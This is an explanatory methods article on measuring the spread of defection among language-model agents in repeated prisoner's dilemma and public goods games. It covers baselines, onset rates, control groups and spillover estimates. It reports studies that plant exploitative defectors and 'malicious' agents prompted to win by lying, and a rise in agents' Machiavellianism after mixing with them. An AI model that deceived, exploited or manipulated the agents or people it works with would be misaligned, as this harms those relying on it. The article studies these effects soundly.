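# Measuring the spread of defection among AI agents in small repeated-game experiments

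## The games, the agents and what counts as spread

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by acting selfishly, but all of them end up worse off if everyone does so. Economists and psychologists have studied such dilemmas for decades by having volunteers play simple games for small sums of money. Researchers now run the same games with AI agents, usually large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT), because companies have begun to deploy such agents in groups. They want to know, among other things, whether selfish behaviour spreads, meaning that once one agent starts to exploit the others, the others start doing it too.

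Most of the experiments are small. Typically, three to ten agents play ten to twenty rounds, and the researchers repeat each condition five to twelve times.

### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. To defect, here and in every game below, is to make the move that pays the individual player more at the expense of the group. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, used the standard payoffs:

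| Your payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

The exact payoffs can affect whether defection spreads. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two cooperators get 7 each, a lone defector gets 10, and a lone cooperator gets 0, as do two players who both defect. An agent facing a defector therefore gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it has one less reason to start defecting in return.

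In a repeated game the same players meet again, so defecting in one round can lower a player's payoff in later rounds. This deterrent is weak when everyone knows which round is the last. A selfish player defects in the final round because there are no later rounds to lose from. Since the players expect defection in the final round whatever they do, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) reports a shift towards defection at the end of its ten-round games.

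The public goods game extends the dilemma to larger groups. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general formula:

payoff of player i = (e − cᵢ) + α × (sum of all contributions) / N

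Here e is the number of tokens each player starts with, cᵢ is the number player i contributes, N is the number of players and α is the multiplier. The multiplier has to lie between 1 and N so that the group gets back more than it put in, but each player gets back less than one token for every token it contributes.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, so every contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each player receives 32. If one player keeps its 20 tokens, the pool of 60 grows to 96 and each player receives 24, which leaves the defector with 44 and the other three with 24. Compared with full contribution, the defector gains 12 tokens, the others lose 8 each, and the group loses 12 in total.

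| Others who contribute 20 | You contribute | You keep | Group total if you contribute | Group total if you keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 | 128 | 116 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 | 116 | 104 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 | 104 | 92 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 | 92 | 80 |

The gain from keeping is 12 tokens in every row, so the incentive to defect is the same before and after another agent defects. An agent that cared only about the current round's tokens would have defected from the start. If an agent begins to defect after another one did, something other than the current round's payoff has to explain it.

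When players can contribute any amount, researchers also have to decide how small a contribution counts as defection. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, count any contribution above zero as cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call an agent a free rider if it gives 5 tokens or fewer out of 20. An agent that drops from 20 tokens to 1 after meeting a defector is therefore still a cooperator under the first rule but becomes a free rider under the second. Researchers need to set their rule before they look at the data, and they should also report the average contribution.

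### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text, so a program has to run the game. Each round, the program sends every agent a prompt with the rules, the round number, and the moves and payoffs so far. Each agent replies with a move, often with a sentence or two of reasoning. The program extracts the move from each reply, calculates the payoffs and adds the round to the history. All agents reply before any of them sees the others' moves for that round, so a defection can't influence another agent's move until the next round.

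The model retains nothing between calls, so another agent's defection can affect it only through text that the program puts in its prompt. The choice of text limits what kinds of spread can occur. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary agent's prompt contains the opponent's number, the last three rounds between the two, and a private memory of at most two sentences that the agent rewrites after each round, so the agent can retaliate against a particular defector. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues instead provide anonymised records of all agents and shuffle the labels every round, so an agent can learn that someone defected but cannot identify the defector in the next round.

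In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) vary which agents can see others' past moves. Each of the ten agents starts with its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result, and the experimenters then add links that let one agent see another's past moves. They describe observation as a "contagion channel". In their public goods game, the groups did best with no links. That result comes from a single small model, and it is not known whether other models behave the same way.

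Some studies let agents exchange messages. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) let groups of four discuss before they contribute, while Seyedin and colleagues allow both public and private messages. An agent can then persuade another to defect within the same round, or promise 15 tokens and give none, so the record of moves alone leaves out part of their interaction.

Most experimenters also leave some randomness in the replies, so the same prompt may produce cooperation on one call and defection on the next. This makes any single defection weak evidence of anything.

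One variant removes the round-by-round choice. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, ask the model to describe a strategy in words and then write it as code, which plays the game. They can run each program against every possible history of a seven-round, four-player game (5,461 situations) and see directly how it responds to defectors. This tests how the model plans to play, which may differ from how it plays when it has to decide every round.

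### The terms

A *group* is a set of agents that play together, and a *run* is one group's complete play of the repeated game. Each run normally counts as one observation, however many agents and moves it contains, because agents that react to one another do not provide independent evidence. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point for copies of a single model.

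A *planted defector* is an agent that the experimenter scripts, prompts or trains to defect. A scripted agent always defects, but a prompted one can still cooperate. Chen and colleagues' prompt, for example, describes an "exploitative hardliner" but permits cooperation when it might lead to a higher payoff later. In the five pairings they print, these agents still defected in all 25 decisions. *Ordinary agents* have not been altered to defect or to cooperate. A *control group* has the same size and setting as the group it is compared with, but no planted defector.

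*Baseline defection* is the defection of ordinary agents in control groups. Its rate can range from zero to 100%. In Seyedin and colleagues' simplest game, which had no messages and no manager, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round, while groups of Qwen Plus never contributed. *CoopEval* (2026) found that current models nearly always defect when nothing in the rules supports cooperation.

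*Spread*, or contagion, is defection by ordinary agents that would not have happened without another agent's defection. A *cascade* is spread in more than one step, where agents that defected because of another agent's defection cause others to defect.

The phrase "would not have happened" is the difficult part. In the invented run below, four agents play a public goods game. C means that an agent contributes its tokens, and D means that it keeps them. All agents see all past moves and know that round 5 is the last.

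| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (planted) | D | D | D | D | D |
| Agent 2 | C | D | D | D | D |
| Agent 3 | C | C | D | C | D |
| Agent 4 | C | C | C | C | D |

This looks like a cascade. Agent 2 defects right after the planted defector's first move, agent 3 follows once two agents are defecting, and agent 4 defects last.

The agents could also produce the seven defections in the table while ignoring each other completely. This could happen if the underlying model defects in one move out of three in rounds 1 to 4, and always in round 5, which it knows is the last. Three such agents would produce four defections on average in the first four rounds and three more in the last. A mixture of influence and independent defection fits equally well. Agent 2 may have reacted to agent 1, while agent 3 defected in round 3 by chance and the last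 round would have looked the same in any case.

The agents' own explanations are of limited help here. Chen and colleagues print one trace in which an ordinary agent defects and gives "I remain open to cooperation" as part of its reason.

Control groups can be used to estimate how many defections are due to spread, but not to identify which ones. If ordinary agents defect in 7 of 15 moves when grouped with a planted defector, and average 4 of 15 across many control runs, then about three of the seven defections are due to spread. A control average of 7 would mean that none are, and an average of 1 would mean that about six are.

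### How people play

In human groups, contributions usually start fairly high and decline over the rounds, even when nobody has planted a defector. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) offered an explanation in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*. They gave 44 students in Zurich the four-player game worked through above and asked each how much he or she would contribute for every average contribution by the others from 0 to 20 tokens. The students played only once, so nobody had a reputation to build. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and another 14% gave more as the others' average rose, up to a point, and then gave less.

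Even the conditional cooperators mostly gave a little less than the others' average, and only 11.9% of their answers were above it. Fischbacher and colleagues inferred that contributions would "spiral downwards" in a repeated game, as players gave slightly less than they had just seen others give.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, followed 140 participants over ten rounds, with new groups every round. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Their simulations showed that contributions can fall even without committed free riders, if people only partly match what others give. For example, if everyone gives 80% of what the others gave in the previous round, a group that starts at 10 tokens each is down to about 4 each by the fifth round.

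The members of such a group lead each other to defect, and their defection counts as spread in the sense above. But this happens in control groups too, so it is already part of baseline defection. A comparison with control groups therefore measures only the spread that the planted defector adds.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared nine language models with people who had played the same networked prisoner's dilemma. The model closest to the human results, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling-off. However, its agents responded to their neighbours' moves differently from people and varied much less among themselves. The human pattern is a good source of hypotheses about AI agents, but experimenters still need to measure the agents' own baseline.

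### Three questions for a study of spread

The first question is whether the ordinary agents changed at all. A fall in the group's average cooperation doesn't show that they did, because the average usually includes the planted defectors. In a group of four cooperators, replacing one with a planted defector lowers the average by a quarter even if the other three keep cooperating. Chen and colleagues report that cooperation among agents running on GPT-5.5 was 95.4% without planted defectors and 83.0% with them. If the five defectors among the 104 agents had a typical number of partners, they would have lowered the average to about 91% even if no one had reacted. The ordinary agents would then account for the remaining drop of roughly eight points.

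Agents that change their behavior may not have done so because another agent defected. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that groups may cooperate out of shared expectations, strategic calculation or simple imitation, and that these are "indistinguishable from behavior alone". It is equally hard to tell from behavior alone why a group stops cooperating.

Agent 4 in the invented run may have reacted to agents 2 and 3, or only to agent 1, which had been defecting in full view since the first round. If it reacted only to agent 1, the defection spread just one step, with a single defector provoking everyone directly, and removing that agent early might have been enough to stop it. But if agents 2 and 3 were passing the behaviour on, it could continue after agent 1 had gone.

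## How much agents defect without a planted defector

Ordinary agents defect even in control groups, which have no planted defector. The cause may be the model, its instructions, or a detail of the set-up, such as the size of the payoffs or how the program reads replies. Any of these can produce the first defection in a group, and the responses to it can grow into a cascade.

### The model and its instructions

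*CoopEval* tests GPT-4o, from May 2024, and five set-ups from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The near-total defection mentioned earlier came from the 2025 models in games played only once. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but in the public goods game it kept its tokens in about 80% of decisions.

Repeating the game with the same partners raised cooperation, but by different amounts in different games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned 77% of what they could have gained by always cooperating instead of always defecting. In a three-player public goods game, they earned only 33%. Some of that shortfall may come from agents responding to each other's defections, but GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and the Qwen model often defected in the first round of the public goods game, when there was nothing yet to respond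 to. Experimenters who use one of these models in a public goods study should expect a high baseline rate of defection.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 in groups of seven over 15 rounds. Their public goods game also let agents join an institution whose members could pay to reward or punish each other. Some of their results:

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20 tokens) | Free riders |
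|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the conventional models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues took this as a sign that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. In *CoopEval*, though, the 2025 models that answered without extended reasoning also defected, so the difference between the two types seems to have shrunk.

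The instructions may explain part of the difference. *CoopEval* told every agent to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal. GPT-4o, which took part in both studies, was never a free rider in the repeated game with rewards and punishments, but kept its tokens about 80% of the time in the one-off game. The rules also differed, so the comparison can't show whether they mattered more than the instructions. But it does show that a model has no single baseline for researchers to look up and reuse.

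The two o3-mini rows show that the model contributed more on average with high reasoning than with low reasoning, but also had four times as many free riders. Researchers should therefore report the share of free riders alongside the average contribution.

### The last round and the remembered rounds

Agents that defect because they know a round is the last will do so with or without a planted defector, so defection in an announced last round can't be used to measure spread. Researchers can decide in advance to exclude that round from the analysis, but expecting defection in it may also change how agents play the earlier rounds.

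The usual remedy is to hide when the game ends. *CoopEval* told agents after each round that there was an 80% chance of another. Under that rule, games would last five rounds on average, but some would stop after one and others would run past fifteen. To avoid such uneven data, *CoopEval* ran every game for fifteen rounds and weighted each round by the chance that a game would have reached it. A study of spread could use the same method to give every group the same number of rounds without telling the agents which is the last.

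How much of the past an agent can see also has a large effect on how much it defects. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds in the prompt from none to 80 in *The Memory Curse*. They tested seven open models released between 2023 and 2025. Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and they ran each setting three times.

Without any history, the agents tended to defect, and in the public goods game they hardly cooperated at all. A memory of two rounds raised cooperation sharply for most models. Extending the memory beyond a few rounds lowered cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of its moves with a memory of two rounds and in 20.6% with a memory of 80.

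To test whether longer prompts were confusing the models, Liu and colleagues replaced the real history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length. Cooperation largely recovered, so the agents were responding to what the history contained. A defection disappears from the prompt after two rounds if the memory is two rounds long, but with a memory of 80 rounds, it and every retaliation that followed stay there for the whole of any small experiment.

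This suggests that memory length mostly affects what happens after the first defection, and has less effect on how soon it comes. Longer memory also makes control groups less alike, because early defections, which some groups avoid by chance, stay in the agents' memory for more rounds. Llama 4 Scout's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 82.6% to 45.8% as memory grew from 2 to 80 rounds, and at 80 the standard deviation was 24 percentage points. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but Liu and colleagues report the same increase in spread across models.

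*CoopEval* found no clear difference between memories of two, three and four rounds in the prisoner's dilemma. This is compatible with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that declines mostly began at longer memories. A ten-round experiment that shows agents the full history goes beyond the range *CoopEval* covered.

### Payoffs and language

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change the incentives, so an agent that cares only about its payoffs should play the same way for 3 points as for 3,000. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do.

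The researchers ran 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each, with the number of rounds announced. The prompt described two suspects under interrogation who want to keep their penalties low. The original penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, and they multiplied these by ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. They used five commercial models from 2025 and 2026, each playing against a copy of itself, and wrote the prompts in five languages.

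| Model | Cooperation at its least cooperative scale | Cooperation at its most cooperative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models changed their behavior with the stakes by more than chance would explain, but higher stakes did not consistently make agents more careful or more greedy. Grok cooperated in 88% of its moves when the penalties were ten times the original, 65% when they were a hundred times, and 87% when they were a thousand times. Different models also moved in different directions, so most of the effect is not visible in the average over all five, which varied by only 15 percentage points.

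The scale already affected cooperation in the first round, before the agents had any history. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 percentage points across the ten scales, so at least part of the effect comes from the numbers in the prompt rather than the other player's behavior. Qwen's varied by only 5 points, which may be noise.

Language mattered about as much. With the original penalties, GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 86% of its moves in English, 55% in French and 50% in Vietnamese. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 44%, 37% and 26%. The Chinese and Arabic results are harder to interpret because those prompts listed penalties but mistakenly told the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept the mistake to match the published prompts, and they don't attribute differences between languages to language alone.

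Each agent also received one sentence about its character, either "You are cooperative" or its selfish counterpart, so these percentages do not strictly measure baseline defection. The sentence often did not have the intended effect. Qwen cooperated in only 7% of its moves when the prompt called it cooperative and in 80% when the prompt called it selfish. Han and colleagues think the story may be ambiguous, because a suspect can cooperate with either the other suspect or the interrogators. Anyone who uses a prompt to create a planted defector should check that it defects.

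In a study of spread, the control groups should therefore have exactly the same numbers, wording and language as the groups with a planted defector, and should run during the same period. Two of the six model names that Han and colleagues used (counting one model they report separately) include no date, so the provider could change the version behind the name at any time. If all the control groups run in one month and all the others in the next, a change in the model could look like spread.

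### Replies that the program cannot read

Language models sometimes give replies from which the program cannot extract a move. In the study by Han and colleagues, the program asked again up to two more times. If all three replies were unreadable, it recorded a defection. The researchers accepted a failure rate of up to 2% in each batch. A higher rate triggered a warning but did not stop the batch.

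Recording failures, such as formatting errors, as defections was reasonable in a study of whether agents cooperate, because it can only make the agents look less cooperative than they are. In a study of how defection spreads, the same rule causes a more serious problem because it creates defections that no agent chose. The other agents see these defections in the history and may retaliate, which can start a real cascade.

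The problem gets worse if failures are more common in one condition. In groups with a planted defector, agents that have met it might write longer replies as they debate how to respond, and longer replies may be harder to read. The extra failures would then add defections to those groups and look like spread. Han and colleagues could compare failure rates across payoff scales for only one of the five models in the table, because the published data for the other four don't include failure rates.

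A safer program keeps prompting the agent until it returns a readable move, logs every failed attempt, and never puts an invented move into the history. If the retries keep failing, the program can stop the run and mark it as failed. The researcher should report how many runs failed in each condition, because dropping them without saying so could leave an unrepresentative set of groups, such as those in which little happened.

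### How often a group starts by itself

Together, these causes determine the *onset rate*, the chance that an agent defects in a given round when nobody in its group has defected before. The onset rate is usually much lower than the overall defection rate in control groups, because the overall rate also includes defections that follow the first one. Other agents may defect in retaliation or imitation, and the first defector may keep defecting out of persistence, the tendency to repeat its own last move.

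To estimate the onset rate, the researcher divides the number of spontaneous defections by the number of moves, counting only moves up to and including the round of the group's first defection. If two agents defect in that round, both defections count as spontaneous, since neither agent had seen the other's move.

Suppose that eight control groups of four agents play ten rounds each. Four groups never defect and contribute all 160 of their moves. In the other four groups, a single agent makes the first defection, in rounds 1, 3, 7 and 9 respectively. The onset rate counts moves only through the round of the first defection, so these groups add 4 + 12 + 28 + 36 = 80 moves. Four first defections in 240 moves give an onset rate of 1.7%. If the agents in these four groups then defect in 60 of their remaining 80 moves, the overall defection rate is 64 out of 320, or 20%, which is twelve times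 the onset rate.

Even a low onset rate affects many groups, because each group makes many moves. If every agent has the same chance p of defecting first, a group of n agents that plays T rounds has at least one defection with probability

1 − (1 − p)^(n × T)

If each of four agents independently has a 2% chance of defecting in each of ten rounds, the probability of at least one defection is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. More than half of the control groups would contain a defection that could set off a cascade.

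| Onset rate | 2 agents, 10 rounds | 4 agents, 10 rounds | 7 agents, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 18% | 41% |
| 1% | 18% | 33% | 65% |
| 2% | 33% | 55% | 88% |
| 5% | 64% | 87% | over 99% |

The 2% row also applies to unreadable replies. If a program cannot read 2% of all moves and records them as defections, 55% of the four-agent groups will contain at least one such defection, even if every agent meant to cooperate throughout.

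When defection starts without a planted defector in some control groups, comparing them with planted groups makes spread look smaller than it is. Suppose that ordinary agents defect in 70% of their moves in round 10 if anyone in their group defected earlier, no matter who it was, and in 2% if nobody did. A planted defector always defects early, so the ordinary agents in its group reach 70%. If 52% of control groups have had a defection by the end of round 9, the average rate across all control groups in round 10 is about 37%. The comparison then shows a difference of 33 percentage points, although the first defection in a group raises the rate by 68 points.

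The distortion is smaller in early rounds. With the same 2% onset rate, only 22% of the control groups have had a defection by the end of round 3. Researchers can also report how many control groups had a defection, and in which round, so that readers can judge how much these defections distorted the comparison.

With few groups, the onset rate is uncertain. Four spontaneous defections in 240 moves are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 4.2%. At those rates, between 18% and 82% of four-agent groups would have at least one defection within ten rounds. Running more control groups narrows this range and can be inexpensive. Han and colleagues paid $3.68 for 2,000 two-player games on GPT-5.4 Nano, although the same games cost $67 on Grok 4.20.

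The formula also assumes that the onset rate is the same in every round, which is often wrong. Some of the *CoopEval* models defected frequently in the first round, and an announced ending raises the rate at the end. Separate estimates of the rate for the first round, the middle rounds and any announced last round are better. A rate that falls during the middle rounds doesn't prove that agents grow more trusting. If groups differ in how prone they are to defect, the prone ones have their first defection early and drop out of the count, leaving only the more cooperative groups.

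*CoopEval* had each agent state the probability of each move in whole percentages, and the program then drew the move at random using those probabilities. This method could help here because an agent that assigns 3% to defection in a clean round gives its onset rate in one reply, whereas a researcher would otherwise have to watch dozens of rounds to estimate it. But whole percentages cannot express a rate of 0.5%, and an agent that states probabilities may behave differently from one that simply chooses. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one move was better and still mixed the two to "stay unpredictable".

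### Groups that have no room to change

Defection can spread only to moves that would otherwise have been cooperative, so the baseline defection rate limits how much spread an experiment can detect. If ordinary agents already defect in 95% of their moves, a planted defector can add at most 5 percentage points. Statisticians call this a *floor effect*, because cooperation is already near its lowest possible value. Adding a planted defector to the one-off games in *CoopEval* would have shown almost nothing about spread, since the 2025 models already defected nearly every time. The same problem arises late in a run, after defection has spread through the control groups without a planted defector.

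A low baseline leaves more room for defection to rise, but it doesn't show that agents would resist a planted defector. In ten of the 28 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, agents cooperated in at least 95% of their moves whatever the length of their memory. This is a *ceiling effect*, where cooperation is so close to its maximum that differences between settings hardly show. Liu and colleagues call these combinations immune to the effect of memory, but the agents' histories contained very few defections to react to, so a planted defector might still have changed their behaviour a great deal.

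An average in the middle of the range can hide groups at both extremes. Across the six models that Han and colleagues ran, agents cooperated in all ten rounds in 28.5% of cases and in none in 11.1%. For Qwen and Grok, these two extremes made up about 60% of cases, compared with 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If half of the control groups always cooperate and the other half always defect, the baseline is 50%, but cooperation can fall in only half of the groups. Researchers should therefore check each group before relying on the average.

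Different baselines also complicate comparisons between models. Suppose a planted defector lowers cooperation from 95% to 75% in one model and from 40% to 20% in another. Cooperation falls by 20 percentage points in both, but that is about a fifth of the first model's baseline and half of the second's. Both measures are valid, and a study that compares models should report the absolute and the relative drop.

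A few trial runs without a planted defector can reveal these problems before the main experiment. If the agents defect almost all the time, the researcher can hide when the game ends, shorten the agents' memory or choose another model. The researcher should not reuse the trial runs as control groups, because the setting was chosen on the basis of those runs and some of them will have looked suitable by luck.

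## Comparing groups with and without a planted defector

The basic experiment on spread compares how often ordinary agents defect in groups with a planted defector and in groups without one. Two easy mistakes can make defection appear to spread when the planted defector has influenced nobody. One is to include the planted defector in the group's average, and the other is to compare the agents with their own earlier behaviour instead of with a control group.

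### What the comparison estimates

Statisticians describe experiments in terms of *potential outcomes*, the results a unit would show under each treatment it could receive. A patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without, and researchers see only one of them. They assign patients at random so that treated and untreated patients are alike on average, and attribute the difference in average outcomes to the drug.

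This reasoning assumes that one patient's drug has no effect on another patient. That assumption fails in a repeated game because agents react to each other. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) reviews methods for cases where each unit's outcome can depend on every unit's treatment. In a group of four agents, each either planted or ordinary, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, so each agent has 16 potential outcomes instead of two.

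A simple study of spread needs only two of them for each ordinary agent. Write 1 for a seat with a planted defector and 0 for a seat with an ordinary agent, and let Y₂ be the share of moves in which the agent in seat 2 defects. If the planted defector sits in seat 1, its effect on the agent in seat 2 is

Y₂(1, 0, 0, 0) − Y₂(0, 0, 0, 0)

The agent in seat 2 is ordinary in both cases, and only its company differs. The average of this difference over seats 2, 3 and 4 is the *spillover effect*. No run can show both outcomes, so the researcher estimates the effect from separate groups:

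spillover effect = ordinary agents' defection rate with a planted defector − ordinary agents' defection rate in control groups

If ordinary agents defect in 35% of their moves with a planted defector and 20% without one, the spillover effect is 15 percentage points, or 4.5 additional defections in the 30 moves that three ordinary agents make in a ten-round run.

The calculation also requires that groups don't influence one another. Statisticians call this *partial interference*, because units affect each other within groups but not between them. This condition is easier to meet with AI agents than with schools or villages, because experimenters only have to start every run with an empty history and give the groups no shared memory.

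Bhadra and Schweinberger distinguish two ways one unit's treatment can affect another unit. For example, a teenager who sees an advertisement for designer clothes may show the advertisement to a friend, or may buy the clothes and wear them where the friend sees them. They use "contagion" only for the second route, in which the teenager's own behaviour affects the friend. In an agent game, the treatment is a script or prompt that the other agents never see, so it can affect them only through what the planted agent does and writes.

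If agents can send messages, a planted agent might persuade the others to defect before its first move. The comparison would then show a spillover effect caused by the planted agent's arguments, not its defection. To study the effect of defection alone, a researcher has to forbid messages or have the planted agent send the same messages an ordinary agent would.

### The mechanical drop

A planted defector lowers the group's average cooperation even if nobody reacts, as noted earlier. To separate this fall from the ordinary agents' reaction, let s be the planted agents' share of all moves. Then

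change in group cooperation = (1 − s) × (change among ordinary agents) + s × (planted agents' cooperation − baseline cooperation)

The second term is the *mechanical drop*. In a group of four with 80% baseline cooperation, one agent that always defects lowers the average by 20 points through this term alone. If the three ordinary agents also cooperate 10 points less, the average falls by another 7.5 points. The total drop is then 27.5 points, of which 20 are mechanical and not due to spread.

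Chen and colleagues apply the same decomposition to their opinion experiments, but report their prisoner's dilemma results only as averages over all agents. Cooperation fell from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7, in addition to the drop for GPT-5.5 described earlier. If the ordinary agents had not reacted, the planted defectors would have had to make about 13% of all moves to cause the GPT-5.5 drop and 16% to cause the GLM-4.7 drop.

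The planted agents' actual share of moves was much smaller. The network has 104 agents, five of them planted, and 312 links. The two agents on each link play each other once per round, for a total of 624 moves. Five agents with the average of six partners each make 30 of those moves, or 4.8%. To reach 13%, each would need about 16 partners.

| | GPT-5.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without planted defectors | 95.4% | 77.9% |
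| Cooperation expected if nobody reacts | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| Cooperation reported, all agents | 83.0% | 65.4% |
| Ordinary agents' defection without planted defectors | 4.6% | 22.1% |
| Ordinary agents' defection with planted defectors | 12.8% | 31.3% |

If the planted agents always defected and had a typical number of partners, the ordinary agents' defection rose by 8.2 points for GPT-5.5 and 9.2 points for GLM-4.7.

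Some of the additional defections were aimed at the planted defectors, but these can't account for the whole rise. Ordinary agents make only about 5% of their moves against a planted defector. Even if all of those moves had switched from cooperation to defection, their defection rate would have risen by only 4.8 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.9 for GLM-4.7. The rest of the rise, at least 3.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 for GLM-4.7, must come from ordinary agents defecting against each other.

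The design of the agents' memory may have encouraged this. After each round, an ordinary agent rewrites one private note covering all its games, with instructions to focus on whether cooperation or defection feels safer. In several of the printed notes, the agent generalizes from one bad partner, as in "Cooperation feels unsafe due to the high risk of exploitation." It then carries that note into its games with everyone else. The control population had the same instruction, so the comparison is still fair, but agents that kept a separate note on each partner might spread defection less.

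Payoffs for a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, suggest the same. With planted defectors, its agents earned an average of 1.538 points per move, more than 30% less than without them. The planted agents' own defections can also lower the average, but these agents play in only about 30 of the 312 games. The average payoff within a game can fall by at most 2 points per move, from 3 under mutual cooperation to 1 under mutual defection, so those games can account for a loss of at most about 0.19 points per move overall. The reported loss is at least 0.66.

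The precision of these estimates is unknown because Chen and colleagues average over three runs per condition and don't report how much the runs differed. All 104 agents belong to one connected network, so each run is a single observation, even though it includes thousands of moves.

The mechanical part grows with the number of planted agents, so it is especially misleading when a study compares groups with different numbers of them. In a simulated financial crisis, Chen and colleagues asked agents to rate on a seven-point scale how likely they were to take actions such as withdrawing their savings or selling their shares. The average over all agents moved 2.796 points towards the planted agents' position with one planted agent and 2.830 points with five. The average over ordinary agents alone moved 2.790 points with one and 2.800 with five, so most of the small increase was mechanical.

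### Agents that change without a planted defector

Even if a researcher leaves the planted agents out of the average, comparing the ordinary agents only with their own starting point doesn't show that the planted agents caused a change, because agents may change simply from playing the game. The opinion experiments by Chen and colleagues have this weakness, because they use a single survey taken before the agents interact as the reference. In the financial crisis scenario, ordinary agents shifted by about 2.8 points whether there were one, five or ten planted agents. Chen and colleagues infer that a single extremist already produces nearly the full shift. But the shift would also be about the same in all three conditions if the ordinary agents had panicked just from talking to each other. A run of the same length with no planted agents would distinguish between these explanations.

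Chang, Luss and colleagues at IBM (2026) included such a condition in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*. Groups of three language models played five rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma, chicken or the stag hunt. Mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players in chicken, while cooperation is the best move in the stag hunt if the other player also cooperates. In each round, every player sent one short message and then chose a separate move against each opponent.

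The researchers told every player in its prompt that it was a competitive game player. "Default" players were otherwise told only to read the instructions and follow the format. "Benevolent" players were also told to value cooperation and honesty, and "malicious" players to win by any means, including lying. Uniform groups had three default players, and mixed groups had one player of each type. The researchers ran each game up to 30 times per model and condition, more than 3,500 games in all, and tracked one default player in each game.

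They measured this player's attitudes and not its moves. Before and after the game, it answered yes/no questions on 12 traits, from a collection published by the AI company Anthropic. Each score is the share of answers that match the trait, from 0 to 1. Chang and colleagues classed four of the traits as antisocial, among them Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Its score changed as follows:

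| Model | Change in uniform groups | Change in mixed groups | Mixed minus uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.06 | +0.36 | +0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

DeepSeek's score rose by 0.25 in the mixed groups, but more than half of that increase also occurred in the uniform groups, where no agent was malicious. Without the uniform groups, the effect would look more than twice as large as it is. Qwen's score fell in both conditions, and only subtracting the change in the uniform groups from the change in the mixed groups shows that the malicious agent made almost no difference.

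The other three antisocial traits follow a similar pattern. The increase in mixed groups was 0.18 to 0.29 for Llama and 0.07 to 0.10 for DeepSeek, but no more than 0.03 for the other two models. The evidence for contagion in this experiment therefore comes from two of the four models.

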